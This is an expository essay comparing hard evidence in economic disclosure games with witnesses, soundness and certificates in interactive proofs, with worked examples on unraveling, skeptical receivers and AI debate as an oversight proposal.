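# Hard evidence in disclosure games and checkable witnesses in interactive proofs

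## Disclosure games and interactive proofs: the basic definitions

Disclosure games and interactive proofs are mathematical models of persuasion without trust. In both, one party knows, or can work out, something that the other cannot, and wants the other to accept a claim whether or not it is true. The other party must decide whether to accept it. Economists have used disclosure games since 1981 to study sellers, managers and litigants who choose which facts to show. Interactive proofs date from 1985 and come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a task requires. They model a machine with little computing time that checks the claims of a much more powerful one.

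The two fields use different names for the same roles. The party that wants its claim accepted is the *sender* in a disclosure game and the *prover* in a proof system. The party that decides is the *receiver* in a disclosure game and the *verifier* in a proof system. In AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that borrows from complexity theory, these roles are called *debaters* and *judge*.

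### The disclosure game

A disclosure game starts with a fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not, which economists call the sender's *type* and write t. The receiver knows the set T of possible types and has a *prior*, a probability for each type. The sender sends a message m, and the receiver sees it and chooses an action a. The sender's payoff u(a, t) and the receiver's payoff v(a, t) depend on the action and the type. An *equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for the receiver after every possible message, such that neither player gains by changing strategy and the beliefs fit both the evidence and the sender's strategy.

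So far nothing restricts what the sender may say. If every type can send every message at no cost, the messages are *cheap talk*. Cheap talk can carry information when different types want different things, but in many settings they all want the same thing. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), gives the example of a lawyer, who wants a favourable ruling whatever the facts of the case. If some form of words made the judge more favourable, every lawyer would use it, and the judge would learn nothing. *Hard evidence* is a message that only some types can send, so receiving it rules out the others.

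The idea goes back to two papers of 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a seller who knows the quality q of a product. The seller names a set D of qualities and states that q lies in it. D can be any set that contains q. The owner of a one-ounce diamond may therefore state that it weighs at least half an ounce, but not that it weighs two ounces. The owner may also say nothing, which amounts to naming the set of all possible weights. Grossman confined the model to statements that an outsider can verify cheaply after the sale. This excludes many ordinary sales claims, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check.

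Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, named a similar model a "persuasion game". A salesman has N pieces of data about a product. He can be as vague as he likes by concealing any of them, but he cannot misreport them. Both papers found that under these rules the buyer learns everything relevant, a result economists now call *unraveling*.

A receiver with a *skeptical belief* assumes the sender is the worst type able to send the message received. In the basic game, the receiver picks the best action after the message arrives. In some models, the receiver instead has *commitment*, which means it announces a decision rule before the sender speaks and must then follow that rule even where another action would look better.

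### Two ways to write evidence

Economists have two equivalent notations for what a sender can prove. The first gives each type t a *message set* M(t), which contains the evidence messages that t can send. From the evidence alone, a receiver who sees m learns only that the sender's type has m in its message set.

Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with a piano. A person either can play (type p) or cannot (type n). There are two messages: to play a classical sonata, c, or to bang on the keys at random, r. Someone who can play is also able to bang on the keys, so

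M(p) = {c, r} and M(n) = {r}.

Playing the sonata proves that the sender is type p. Banging proves nothing, since either type could do it, so a person who cannot play has no way to prove that they can't. In general, hard evidence may let a sender prove a claim when it is true but not disprove it when it is false.

The second notation lists what each type can prove instead of the messages it can send. An *event* is a set of types, and E(t) is the collection of events that type t can prove. In the piano example E(p) = {{p}, T} and E(n) = {T}, where proving T, the set of all types, means proving nothing. Such a list describes a possible evidence structure only if it meets two conditions. First, evidence must be true, meaning that a type can prove only events that contain it. Second, evidence must be consistent, meaning that if some type can prove an event, every other type in that event can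 prove it too. To see why consistency is needed, suppose there are three types, and type 1 has a document that supposedly proves "type 1 or type 2", but type 2 has no such document. Anyone who sees the document can then exclude type 2 as well as type 3, so it really proves "type 1". When both conditions hold, some assignment of message sets generates exactly the list E(t), so one can translate between the two notations.

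Both notations let the sender present only one piece of evidence, but a "message" can be defined as a bundle of several documents. The limit therefore matters only if the sender cannot put everything she has into one bundle. Economists call an evidence structure *normal* if every type has one message that proves as much as all of her messages together. The piano example is normal, but it would not be if there were two kinds of music and time for only one piece. Some people play only classical, some only blues, some both and some neither. A sonata proves that the pianist plays classical but not whether she also plays blues, and a blues number proves that she plays blues but not whether she also plays classical. A pianist who plays both has no single performance that proves it.

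### Claims, witnesses and verifiers

Complexity theorists start from a *decision problem*, a yes-or-no question about an input *x*. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, write such a problem as a pair (X, S), where X is the set of inputs and S is the subset for which the answer is yes. Older papers write inputs as strings of bits and call the set of yes-inputs a *language*, L, so claiming that the answer is yes for x means claiming that x belongs to L. Prover and verifier both see x, but the verifier may not have time to work out the answer. It has only *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

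For many problems, a short hint makes up for the verifier's lack of time. For example, a prover can show that 8,051 is composite, that is, a product of two smaller whole numbers, by sending the factor 83. The verifier can then divide and find that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The number 83 is a *witness*, a string that passes an efficient test and exists exactly when the claim is true. A prover can also send 83, or any other number, in support of the claim that 8,053 is composite. But 8,053 is prime, so dividing it by any whole number strictly between 1 and 8,053 leaves a remainder, and the verifier rejects every such number.

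The class of problems with witnesses of this kind is *NP*. Goldwasser's *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* defines a language L as being in NP if there is a polynomial-time verifier V such that x belongs to L exactly when some string y, of length polynomial in that of x, makes V(x, y) true. The factor example is simple, but it slightly overstates the need for a prover, because computers can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time without help. A more typical case is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Such an assignment is a witness and is easy to check. Researchers generally believe that no efficient method finds one for every formula that has one.

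A proof system must meet two requirements, which Umans states in *Lecture 14*. *Completeness* means that "true assertions have proofs", so for every true claim there is some string the prover can send that the verifier accepts. *Soundness* means that "false assertions have no proofs", so for a false claim the verifier rejects every string the prover could send. Neither requirement gives the prover a way to prove that the answer is no. If x is prime, the verifier in the factor example rejects, but the rejection shows only that this prover sent no factor.

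A *certificate* is a related notion for inputs that the verifier has to read one position at a time. It is a set of positions whose values determine the answer, whatever the other positions hold. If the question is whether a list of bits contains a 1, any one position that holds a 1 is a certificate for yes, but a certificate for no has to include every position.

### Interactive proofs

An *interactive proof* replaces the single string with a conversation and lets the verifier toss coins. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) give the prover unlimited computing power and the verifier polynomial time. Completeness now means that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability close to one. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false claim accepted with more than a tiny probability, so the verifier needs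 to trust only that its own coins are random. Repeating the conversation and taking a majority vote makes the error smaller.

One of their examples shows why the verifier tosses coins. A number y is a square modulo x if the square of some whole number leaves remainder y when divided by x. (Modulo 7, the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4.) A prover wants to show that a given y, which has no factor in common with x, is not a square. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and picks a random number z that also has no factor in common with x. It sends the remainder of z² if the coin lands heads and the remainder of yz² if it lands tails, then asks the prover which of the two it sent. If y is not a square, the remainder of z² is always a square and the remainder of yz² never is, so a powerful prover answers correctly every time. If y is a square, both remainders are random squares with the same distribution,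 so the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right n times in a row is 1 in 2ⁿ.

László Babai independently developed a similar system, and both systems appeared at the same conference in 1985. In Babai's version (described in Babai and Moran 1988), King Arthur is the verifier and the wizard Merlin is the prover. Arthur recognises Merlin's intellect but does not trust him. The formal difference is that Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that the two systems can verify exactly the same languages, even though revealing the coin tosses looks like a serious handicap for Arthur.

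### Refereed games

In a *refereed game*, the verifier, called the referee, hears from two provers, one arguing that x belongs to L and the other that it does not. The model grew out of *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1988), which considered a weak verifier that consults an all-powerful oracle over lines that an adversary can corrupt. The paper assumes that some messages arrive intact, so the verifier receives both true and false answers and has to tell them apart. This lets it settle far more questions than a witness would. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), a learner uses the same setup to judge the quality of opaque predictive models with the help of two competing provers, one of which is honest.

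### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest of this kind for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner of this zero-sum game. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper treats whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

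A theorem about debate needs a mathematical substitute for the human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses what one can call a *judgment oracle*, which answers one small question each time a debater or the verifier asks it. Completeness and soundness then take a two-sided form. When the right answer is yes, the honest debater for yes must win with probability at least c > 1/2 against every opponent. When the right answer is no, the debater for yes, whatever its strategy, may win with probability at most s < 1/2 against an honest opponent.

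### Three references

One example illustrates both theories. A job applicant has three references, each either good (1) or bad (0), and all eight combinations are equally likely. The employer should hire the applicant if at least two references are good and reject otherwise. The applicant knows all three references and wants the job in every case. Economists often use hiring decisions like this one. In Lipman's *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), for example, an employer who cannot change the wage wants to hire only applicants whose productivity exceeds it.

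The example is a disclosure game with two actions and eight types, from 000 to 111, each with prior probability 1/8. It is also a decision problem, in which the task is to determine whether a hidden three-bit input has at least two 1s.

Without any information, the employer can do no better than an error probability of one half. Hiring is correct for four of the eight combinations (110, 101, 011 and 111), so an employer who always hires is wrong about the other four, and one who always rejects is wrong about these four. Tossing a coin gives the same error probability.

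To do better, the employer needs something from the applicant that it can check. What do economists and complexity theorists each assume when they treat a message as checkable?

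## What stops a sender from faking the message

Economists assume that a sender without the evidence cannot send the message, while complexity theorists let every prover send any string and rely on a test to reject the bad ones. Each approach can be translated into the other, but doing so shows that they also differ in what the receiver can see.

### Message sets as an assumption

A disclosure game has no step in which anyone examines a document. The message sets M(t) are part of the game's description, like the payoffs, and type t cannot send a message m that is not in M(t). Before the game begins, the economist therefore has to decide which messages each type can fake.

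Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that someone who shows a house deed with her name on it proves that she has either owned a house or acquired a forged document. Suppose there are three types of sender: an owner, a non-owner with a forged deed, and a non-owner without one. The first two can both show a deed, so the deed rules out only the third. It proves ownership only if the model leaves out the forger.

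Contract theorists make a similar assumption when they start from a list of facts a court can verify. Bull and Watson (2000), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, objected that a court can react only to the evidence the parties bring. They modelled evidence as documents whose existence depends on what happened. In their main example, a debtor either has or has not paid a creditor.

| Document | Who can present it | Available if the debtor paid | Available if the debtor did not pay |
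|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt from the creditor | Debtor | Yes | No |
| Cancelled cheque | Debtor | Yes | No |
| A friend's testimony of payment | Debtor | Yes | Yes |
| Bank notice of a bounced cheque | Creditor | No | Yes |
| A colleague's testimony of non-payment | Creditor | Yes | Yes |

Both sides can always find a witness, so the testimonies are cheap talk. Bull and Watson suggest that a player can present any other document at a cost that depends on the state. The cost is zero if the document exists and prohibitive if it does not. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) describes the classical treatment of evidence in mechanism design (the study of rules for people with private information) in the same way, with each piece of evidence costing either zero or infinity.

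On this reading, a message set is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the stakes. If a convincing forgery of a cheque costs £10,000, a modeller can reasonably leave the forgery out of M(t) in a dispute over £500, but not in one over £1 million.

### From a test to message sets

To turn a test into an evidence structure, take any V that accepts or rejects each pair of a type t and a message m. Let M(t) contain the messages that pass when the type is t:

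M(t) = {m : V(t, m) accepts}.

A message m then proves the event T(m), the set of all types for which m passes. These events meet both conditions on evidence. Truth holds because m passes for any type t that can send it, so t is in T(m). Consistency holds because m passes for every other type s in T(m), so m is in M(s) and s can also prove T(m). Both conditions hold for every test, even a useless one that accepts everything.

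In the factor example, the type t is a whole number, and V(t, m) accepts if m divides t and lies strictly between 1 and t. A sender of type 8,051 can send 83 or 97. The message 83 proves that the type is a larger multiple of 83 (166, 249, 332 and so on) and is therefore composite. A sender of type 8,053, which is prime, has no such message. Since a sender in a disclosure game can always stay silent, the model also includes a blank message that V accepts for every type.

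### From message sets to a test

The reverse translation lets every type send every message, tests whether m belongs to M(t), and punishes the sender if it doesn't. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) describes both versions. In what mechanism designers call *partial verification*, an agent's true type limits which reports it can make. In *probabilistic verification*, an agent can report anything, but a false report is caught with some probability.

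Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, use both a restriction and a penalty. In their example, a politician asks two economists on opposite sides of a minimum wage dispute for four historical cases each. The politician checks all eight, and an economist who submits a case that does not support her side loses at once. In the general model, an agent who plays an unavailable action against an available one gets 0 and the opponent gets 1. If both play unavailable actions, each gets 1/2. Both agents can always take the default action of doing nothing.

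This penalty is large enough to make the two versions equivalent. Payoffs are probabilities of winning, so an agent who fakes against an opponent playing an available action gets the lowest possible payoff, 0. If the opponent also fakes, the agent gets 1/2, but would get 1 by doing nothing. Neither agent ever gains by faking, so removing the unavailable actions doesn't change the value of the game.

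If there is a single sender and the test always runs and never errs, a failed test only has to leave her no better off than if she had sent some message she really has, such as silence. If the employer rejects applicants who show nothing, rejection is also enough to deter a fake reference.

The condition is harder to meet if the receiver catches fakes only some of the time. Let q be the probability of catching a fake, h the sender's payoff from her best genuine message, g her payoff from a fake that goes through, and p her payoff if the receiver catches her. Faking does not pay if

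qp + (1 − q)g ≤ h, which is the same as h − p ≥ ((1 − q)/q)(g − h).

An applicant who values the job at 1 and otherwise expects nothing has h = 0 and g = 1. If the employer catches one fake in four, the penalty must be at least three times the value of the job to deter faking. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) notes the same trade-off for audits, where less frequent checks require a larger threat. An employer who can only refuse to hire cannot threaten such a penalty, so the two models are not equivalent for that employer.

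A failed test can also give the receiver information that the original message sets did not allow. Suppose an applicant can show a good reference but cannot show a bad one. If she may claim anything, and the employer checks her claim that the first reference is good, a failure shows that it is bad. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) stress that a speaker in their model who can make a statement when it is true need not be able to prove when it is unavailable. If a sender could profit from such a proof, she might fail the test on purpose. The penalty removes this temptation only if it applies to every failure, whatever the receiver learns from it. A receiver who can commit in advance can promise that, but one who chooses the best action after the test may prefer not to punish.

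### When a message is a witness

Let A be a set of types, such as the applicants the employer should hire. A message m is a witness for the claim "the type is in A" exactly when every type that can send m is in A.

To prove this, suppose the receiver accepts the claim whenever m arrives. Soundness then requires that no type outside A can send m, which is the stated condition. Let W be the set of all messages that satisfy this condition. The rule that accepts exactly the messages in W is sound. No sound rule accepts any other message, because for each message outside W, some type outside A can send it.

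A rule is complete when every type in A can send a message that leads to acceptance. The rule W is complete exactly when every type in A has at least one message in W, and one can then call A *fully provable*. If W is not complete, no sound rule is. A is fully provable exactly when it is a union of events, each of which some type can prove.

Normal evidence structures, in which each type can present all her evidence at once, allow a simpler description. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2019) treats M(t) as the set of types that t can imitate. Every type can imitate itself, and if t can imitate s and s can imitate r, then t can imitate r. A set of types A is fully provable exactly when no type outside A can imitate a type inside it.

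Suppose some type x in A has no witness. Then for every message x can send, some type outside A can send it too. Let B be a set containing one such type for each message. Glazer and Rubinstein show that under any rule the receiver announces, including a randomized one, the error probabilities for x and the members of B add up to at least 1. Let α be the highest probability of acceptance that x can obtain. The receiver wrongly rejects x with probability 1 − α. But some member of B can send the same message as x, so the receiver wrongly accepts that type with probability at least α. The receiver therefore cannot avoid these errors, and they matter unless the types involved are very rare.

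### What the verifier sees and what the receiver sees

The test V(t, m) takes the type t as an input. The verifier in a proof system can run this test because it holds the whole input. It can see the number 8,051 and divide it by 83, and lacks only the time to find the factor. The receiver in a disclosure game has unlimited computing power but has never seen t. If the number is hidden, the message "83" does not persuade the receiver, because every type of sender can send it. A receiver who could see the number and had unlimited computing power would not need a sender.

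The translation therefore needs someone who can apply the test to the hidden type. In Grossman's model, outsiders can verify the seller's statement after the sale. In Heckett and Conitzer's paper, a politician looks up eight cases in a historical record that is open to inspection but too long to read in full.

Certificates apply when, as in the politician's case, the input is hidden but the verifier can read it one position at a time. They are the closest match between the two theories. In *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) represent a certificate as a partial assignment, a list of positions and their values.

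This becomes a disclosure game if the type is the hidden input and a message is any true partial assignment. The message proves that the input agrees with it. By the witness condition, the message is a witness for yes exactly when the answer is yes for every input that agrees with it, which is the definition of a certificate.

In the example of the three references, the message 11∗ shows that the first two are good and leaves the third unread. It agrees with the inputs 110 and 111, and the employer should hire in both cases, so two good references form a certificate. One good reference is not enough, because 1∗∗ also agrees with 100, where the employer should not hire. The inputs for which the employer should hire are the union of {110, 111}, {101, 111} and {011, 111}, so the claim "this applicant should be hired" is fully provable if the applicant can show two references. An employer who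 picks references without the applicant's help may find one good and one bad, and then has to read the third.

The saving can be much larger for a function called Tribes, which Kayal and colleagues discuss. Its input is divided into blocks of bits, and its answer is yes if every block contains a 1. A certificate for yes consists of the position of a 1 in each block, and a certificate for no consists of one whole block of 0s. With 100 blocks of 100 bits, 100 positions are enough for either answer, while a reader without a certificate may have to check all 10,000.

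All this works only if the receiver can trust what it reads. In an interactive proof, the verifier reads the positions itself from an input that the prover cannot alter, so the prover only has to say where to look. An applicant who retypes her own references, by contrast, could change them. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a method for checking AI systems with a single prover. The verifier needs to inspect a few entries in a long record of questions to an oracle, such as a human expert or a database, and the oracle's answers. No one has written down the record in advance, so the verifier has to ask the untrusted prover for the entries. It can check an answer by asking the oracle the same question, but it also needs a proof that this was the right question to ask.

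Complexity theorists also study inputs that are only partly hidden. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023) defines an *interactive proof of proximity* in which the verifier reads one part of the input in full and can only query the other. The first part corresponds to what sender and receiver both know, and the second to the type. The guarantee is weaker than a certificate's, because the verifier has to reject only inputs that are far from every yes-input. The cheating prover is still as well informed as any sender. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) requires soundness even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and the entire input, although its honest prover has only the access that the problem specifies.

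### Signatures and the sender's computing power

A digital signature is a common defence against forged documents, and its security depends on limits to the sender's computing power. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. With the secret key she can compute a signature for any document, which is a string that passes a test anyone can run with the public key. A valid signature exists for every document, and a stranger could send it if he found it, but as far as anyone knows, he cannot find it in a feasible amount of time without the secret key.

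This is weaker than the soundness of an interactive proof, because a prover with unlimited computing power could forge every signature. Chen and colleagues distinguish *statistical soundness*, which holds even against such provers, from *computational soundness*, which holds only against provers limited to polynomial time. Signatures offer only computational soundness, so treating them as hard evidence requires defining M(t) as the set of strings that type t can compute in a feasible time. A valid signature then proves that the sender got it from someone with the secret key, or that somebody has stolen the key or broken the scheme, which is the same kind of gap the house deed had.

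These sets grow whenever someone finds a better method of computing, unlike the message sets of a disclosure game. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that an AI model found on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without noticing the symmetry that the attack exploits. For the smallest keys, the attack reduced the expected work needed to recover the secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack is still impractical against larger keys, and HAWK was not yet in use.

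Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the statement, "have always existed". So whether a message that relies on such cryptography counts as hard evidence depends on what people know how to compute, which can change while the documents, the keys and the test stay the same.

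### Claims provable in only one direction

The security of a signature scheme is easier to disprove than to prove. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether the code recovers keys and signs chosen messages. A working attack is thus a witness that a scheme is weak. The designers have no comparable witness that it is strong and can only point to attacks that have failed.

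Disclosure games have this asymmetry whenever a claim A is fully provable and its complement is not. For example, a person can prove that she can play the piano, but not that she can't. In Jiang's example, a hedge fund manager shows investors the fund's trading record from a trial period. Investors do not know when the trial began, so the manager can leave out the earliest weeks. An older fund can therefore imitate a younger one, but not the reverse. The manager can prove that the full record covers at least 52 weeks, but not that it covers at most 52.

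Complexity theorists make the same distinction between NP and *coNP*, the class of problems whose no-answers have witnesses. No one has found a kind of short witness that works for every unsatisfiable formula, and most researchers believe none exists. If they are right, NP and coNP are different classes. The asymmetry is a conjecture in complexity theory, whereas in a disclosure game the economist builds it in by choosing the message sets.

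*On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) measures certificates by counting positions. Let C₁(f) be the number of positions that suffice to certify any yes-input of f, and C₀(f) the corresponding number for no-inputs. Both are 2 for the three references. For the question of whether a list of n bits contains a 1, C₁ is 1 and C₀ is n. The product of the two numbers also limits how much a prover can help, because a reader without help never needs to read more than C₀ × C₁ positions. In the Tribes example, this product is 100 × 100 = 10,000, which is the length of the whole input.

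### Who holds the document

A witness doesn't help the receiver if the person who has it prefers to hide it. Bull and Watson consider a document d that exists in state a but not in state b. They call its disclosure *positive evidence* of a and its non-disclosure *negative evidence* of b. Two people want a court to make the first pay the second in state a and order no payment in state b. If the second person holds d, she will present it to get paid. If only the first person holds it, no contract can achieve this arrangement, because he does better by hiding it. The arrangement becomes possible if he has another document that exists only in state b, since the contract can then make him pay unless he shows it. What a court can verify therefore depends on who has which documents and what they gain by showing them.

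Bull and Watson also found that cheap documents, the ones available in every state, add nothing in their setting. Bond (2006), in *Are cheap talk and hard evidence both needed in the courtroom?*, showed that this depends on what the court is able to impose. In his example, a contractor should pay a client a fine F if he has not done a job. The only evidence is the finished product, which the client holds if the contractor has done the work. The client would rather hide it and collect the fine. Bond's solution is to let the contractor make a cheap statement admitting that he did not do the job, and to have the court rule as follows:

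| | Contractor says nothing | Contractor admits failure |
|---|---|---|
| Client shows the product | No payment | Contractor pays slightly more than F |
| Client shows nothing | A lottery that both dislike | Contractor pays F |

The client would rather receive nothing for certain than face the lottery, and the contractor would rather pay F for certain. A client who has the product therefore does better by showing it, whatever the contractor says, so the contractor has no reason to admit failure. If there is no product, the contractor prefers admitting failure to facing the lottery. The scheme works only if at least one of them dislikes risk and they cannot renegotiate to avoid the lottery.

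Courts sometimes rely on negative evidence too, though Bull and Watson note that American courts generally find it less compelling. In *State v. Simons*, an 1845 case they cite, the state charged Simons with selling spirits without a licence. It presented no evidence that he lacked one, but the court considered his failure to produce a licence sufficient. This reasoning assumes that Simons would have shown a licence if he had one.

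## What the receiver concludes when nothing is shown

In *State v. Simons*, the court took the missing licence as proof that Simons had none. A verifier in a proof system that receives no valid witness rejects the claim without concluding that it is false. It does this whether true claims are common or rare, so it needs no prior. The receiver in a disclosure game also asks why a sender who wants to be believed chose to show nothing.

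### Unraveling

Suppose the applicant with three references wants a high wage, and the employer sets the wage equal to its estimate of how many references are good. She can show any of the references or none. Of the eight equally likely combinations of good and bad references, one has no good reference, three have one, three have two and one has three, so the average number of good references is 1.5.

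If no applicant showed anything, everyone would get a wage of 1.5, so applicants with two or three good references would gain by showing them. Once they did, the silent applicants would average 0.75 good references, so those with one would gain by showing it. Only applicants with none would then stay silent, and their wage would be 0.

Grossman and Milgrom proved that this is the only equilibrium outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues give a version of the proof that starts with the best type and works down. An applicant with three good references can show all three and get 3, so she gets 3 in any equilibrium. The message that earns this wage must prove that she has three, because otherwise a weaker applicant would copy it. An applicant with two can prove that she has at least two, so she gets at least 2. Nobody with three sends the same message as her, so she gets exactly 2. By the same reasoning,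 applicants with one good reference get 1 and those with none get 0.

The argument works even if applicants can't prove exactly what they are. In an example from Lipman, someone with $20 can prove that she has at least $10 by showing $10, but she can never prove that she isn't hiding more. Unraveling needs only that each type can prove something that is true of her but of no worse type.

Silence can therefore reveal a fact that no message could prove. If every pianist gains by playing, the receiver can conclude that someone who refuses to play can't.

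For this to work, the receiver has to know which types are possible and what each could show. The result is the same for any prior that gives every type some chance. The sender also has to gain from every improvement in the receiver's estimate, and showing evidence has to be free. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, showing evidence is costly. Suppose the sender's value is uniform on [0,1] and proving it costs c. A sender at the cutoff k is indifferent between k − c, which she gets by proving her value, and k/2, the average value of those who stay silent. So k = 2c, and a cost of 0.1 keeps everyone with a value below 0.2 silent.

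### A skeptical receiver as a verifier

When the employer can only hire or reject, a fully skeptical employer hires only if even the worst type able to send the message deserves the job. This is the witness condition from the previous section, so the skeptical employer accepts exactly the messages that a sound rule can accept, as an NP verifier does. To apply the rule, the employer has to know which messages each type can send, but not how likely each type is.

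The skeptical belief may be wrong. If an applicant with one good reference shows nothing, the employer will believe she has none. Rejecting her is still correct, because anyone with two good references would have shown them.

The skeptical equilibrium is not the only one. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider an employer who must pay a fixed wage, when the average applicant is worth more than that wage. In another equilibrium, applicants prove nothing and the employer hires them all. The best applicant could prove how good she is, but she already has the job, so unraveling never starts. With the three references, an employer who sees no evidence from anyone is indifferent, so hiring everyone is an equilibrium there too. Its error probability is one half, compared with zero in the skeptical equilibrium. A proof system must be sound by definition, which excludes the lenient rule of hiring everyone,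 but an economist has to find a reason to expect the skeptical equilibrium.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

Unraveling fails if the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that she has none. Dye introduced this model in 1985, and Jung and Kwon corrected his analysis three years later. The sender wants the receiver's estimate of her value v to be as high as possible. With probability q she has evidence that proves v exactly, and otherwise she can prove nothing.

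Let v* be the receiver's estimate after silence. A sender with evidence shows it if v is above v* and hides it if v is below. The silent group therefore consists of everyone without evidence and everyone with evidence of a value up to v*. In equilibrium the estimate has to equal the average of this group:

v* = E[v | no evidence or v ≤ v*].

As Ben-Porath and colleagues note, this equation always has exactly one solution.

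Suppose v is uniform on [0,1] and q = 1/2. Senders without evidence make up 1/2 of all senders and have an average value of 1/2. Senders who hide evidence make up v*/2 of all senders and have an average value of v*/2. So

v* = (1/4 + v*²/4) / (1/2 + v*/2) = (1 + v*²) / (2(1 + v*)).

Multiplying out gives v*² + 2v* − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is v* = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. For any other q, the same steps give v* = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − q). The sender stays silent with probability s, and a fraction 1 − s of silent senders are hiding evidence.

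| Probability of holding evidence | Probability of silence | Estimate after silence | Share of silent senders who hide evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.414 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.240 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 90% |

As q, the share of senders who hold evidence, approaches 1, the estimate after silence falls to 0 and full unraveling returns. Senders with a high value and no evidence lose the most. If 99% of senders hold evidence, a sender with a value of 0.9 and no evidence gets an estimate of 0.091.

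The prior now matters a great deal. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, defined what it means for a receiver to expect more evidence under one prior than under another. He showed that this holds exactly when the receiver, whatever its preferences, responds less favourably to every message under the first prior.

Accountants and financial economists widely use Dye's model. In one application by Shin, which Ben-Porath and colleagues describe, a firm runs several projects, and its manager sometimes learns whether a project succeeded or failed. The manager announces successes at once and never announces failures. Silence therefore lowers the share price, whereas under compulsory disclosure it would mean only that there was no news. A late success also raises the price more than an early one, because by then investors suspect a failure.

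Being able to hide bad results can also distort which projects managers choose. Suppose one project is worth 4 for certain, while another is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. Investors can't expect a manager who cares only about the current share price to choose the first. If they did, they would price the firm at 4 when she disclosed nothing. She could then secretly choose the gamble, prove a 6 if she got one, and otherwise stay silent and still be priced at 4. Ben-Porath and colleagues found that such incentives can cost up to half of the firm's maximum expected value, but no more.

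### Average error and worst-case soundness

Economists usually judge a receiver's rule by its average performance under the prior. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, look for rules that maximize the probability that the listener accepts justified requests and rejects unjustified ones. Soundness instead limits the probability of error separately for every false claim.

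The two standards can require opposite responses to silence. Suppose a fraction p of applicants deserve the job, and a deserving applicant can prove it with probability q. If the employer rejects everyone who is silent, it turns away the deserving applicants who lack proof, so its error probability is p(1 − q). If it hires everyone who is silent, it hires all the undeserving, so its error probability is 1 − p. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the error probabilities are 0.45 and 0.10. An employer who minimizes average error will hire silent applicants, although every undeserving applicant then gets the job. A sound verifier never accepts a false claim, so it will reject silent applicants. It is not complete, because it turns away half of the deserving ones.

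The lenient rule's low average error also depends on who applies. If undeserving people hear about the rule and become half of the applicants, the error probability of hiring silent applicants rises from 0.10 to 0.50, while that of rejecting them is 0.25. An employer who knows the new proportion will switch to rejecting them, but one who still uses the old prior will not. The sound rule guarantees that no undeserving applicant gets the job, both before and after this change in who applies.

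### Fixing the rule in advance

The protocol fixes a verifier's test before the prover sends anything. A receiver normally decides after the sender has chosen what to show, so it can't credibly threaten to punish silence if it would rather not carry out the threat. If the receiver could commit to its responses in advance, it could do at least as well, since it could commit to what it would have done anyway. Surprisingly, with hard evidence it often can't do any better.

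Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, give the example of a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. There is a 50% chance that the professor has no evidence and is worth 60 on average, a 25% chance that he has good news and is worth 90, and a 25% chance that he has bad news and is worth 30. If the dean does not commit to a pay rule in advance, a professor with good news shows it and gets 90. A professor with bad news hides it, and the dean cannot tell him from one with no evidence. The dean therefore pays any silent professor the average value of the two groups, (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30)/0.75 = 50.

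The dean could not do better by committing to a salary policy in advance. To persuade a professor with bad news to show it, the dean would have to pay him at least as much as a silent professor. But a professor with bad news is worth less than one without evidence, so paying him more would move salaries further from what the professors are worth. The best policy pays both of them 50, as in the game without commitment.

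For accept-or-reject decisions, Glazer and Rubinstein showed in their paper on the pragmatics of persuasion that the listener's best rule need not involve randomization, and that every best rule remains optimal once the speaker has responded to it, so the listener has no reason to abandon it. Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, extended these results to more than two actions, provided that the listener's utility is a concave function of the speaker's. Roughly, this means that each further gain to the speaker adds less to the listener's utility, or reduces it more, than the last. The condition always holds with only two actions, because a straight line can connect any two points.

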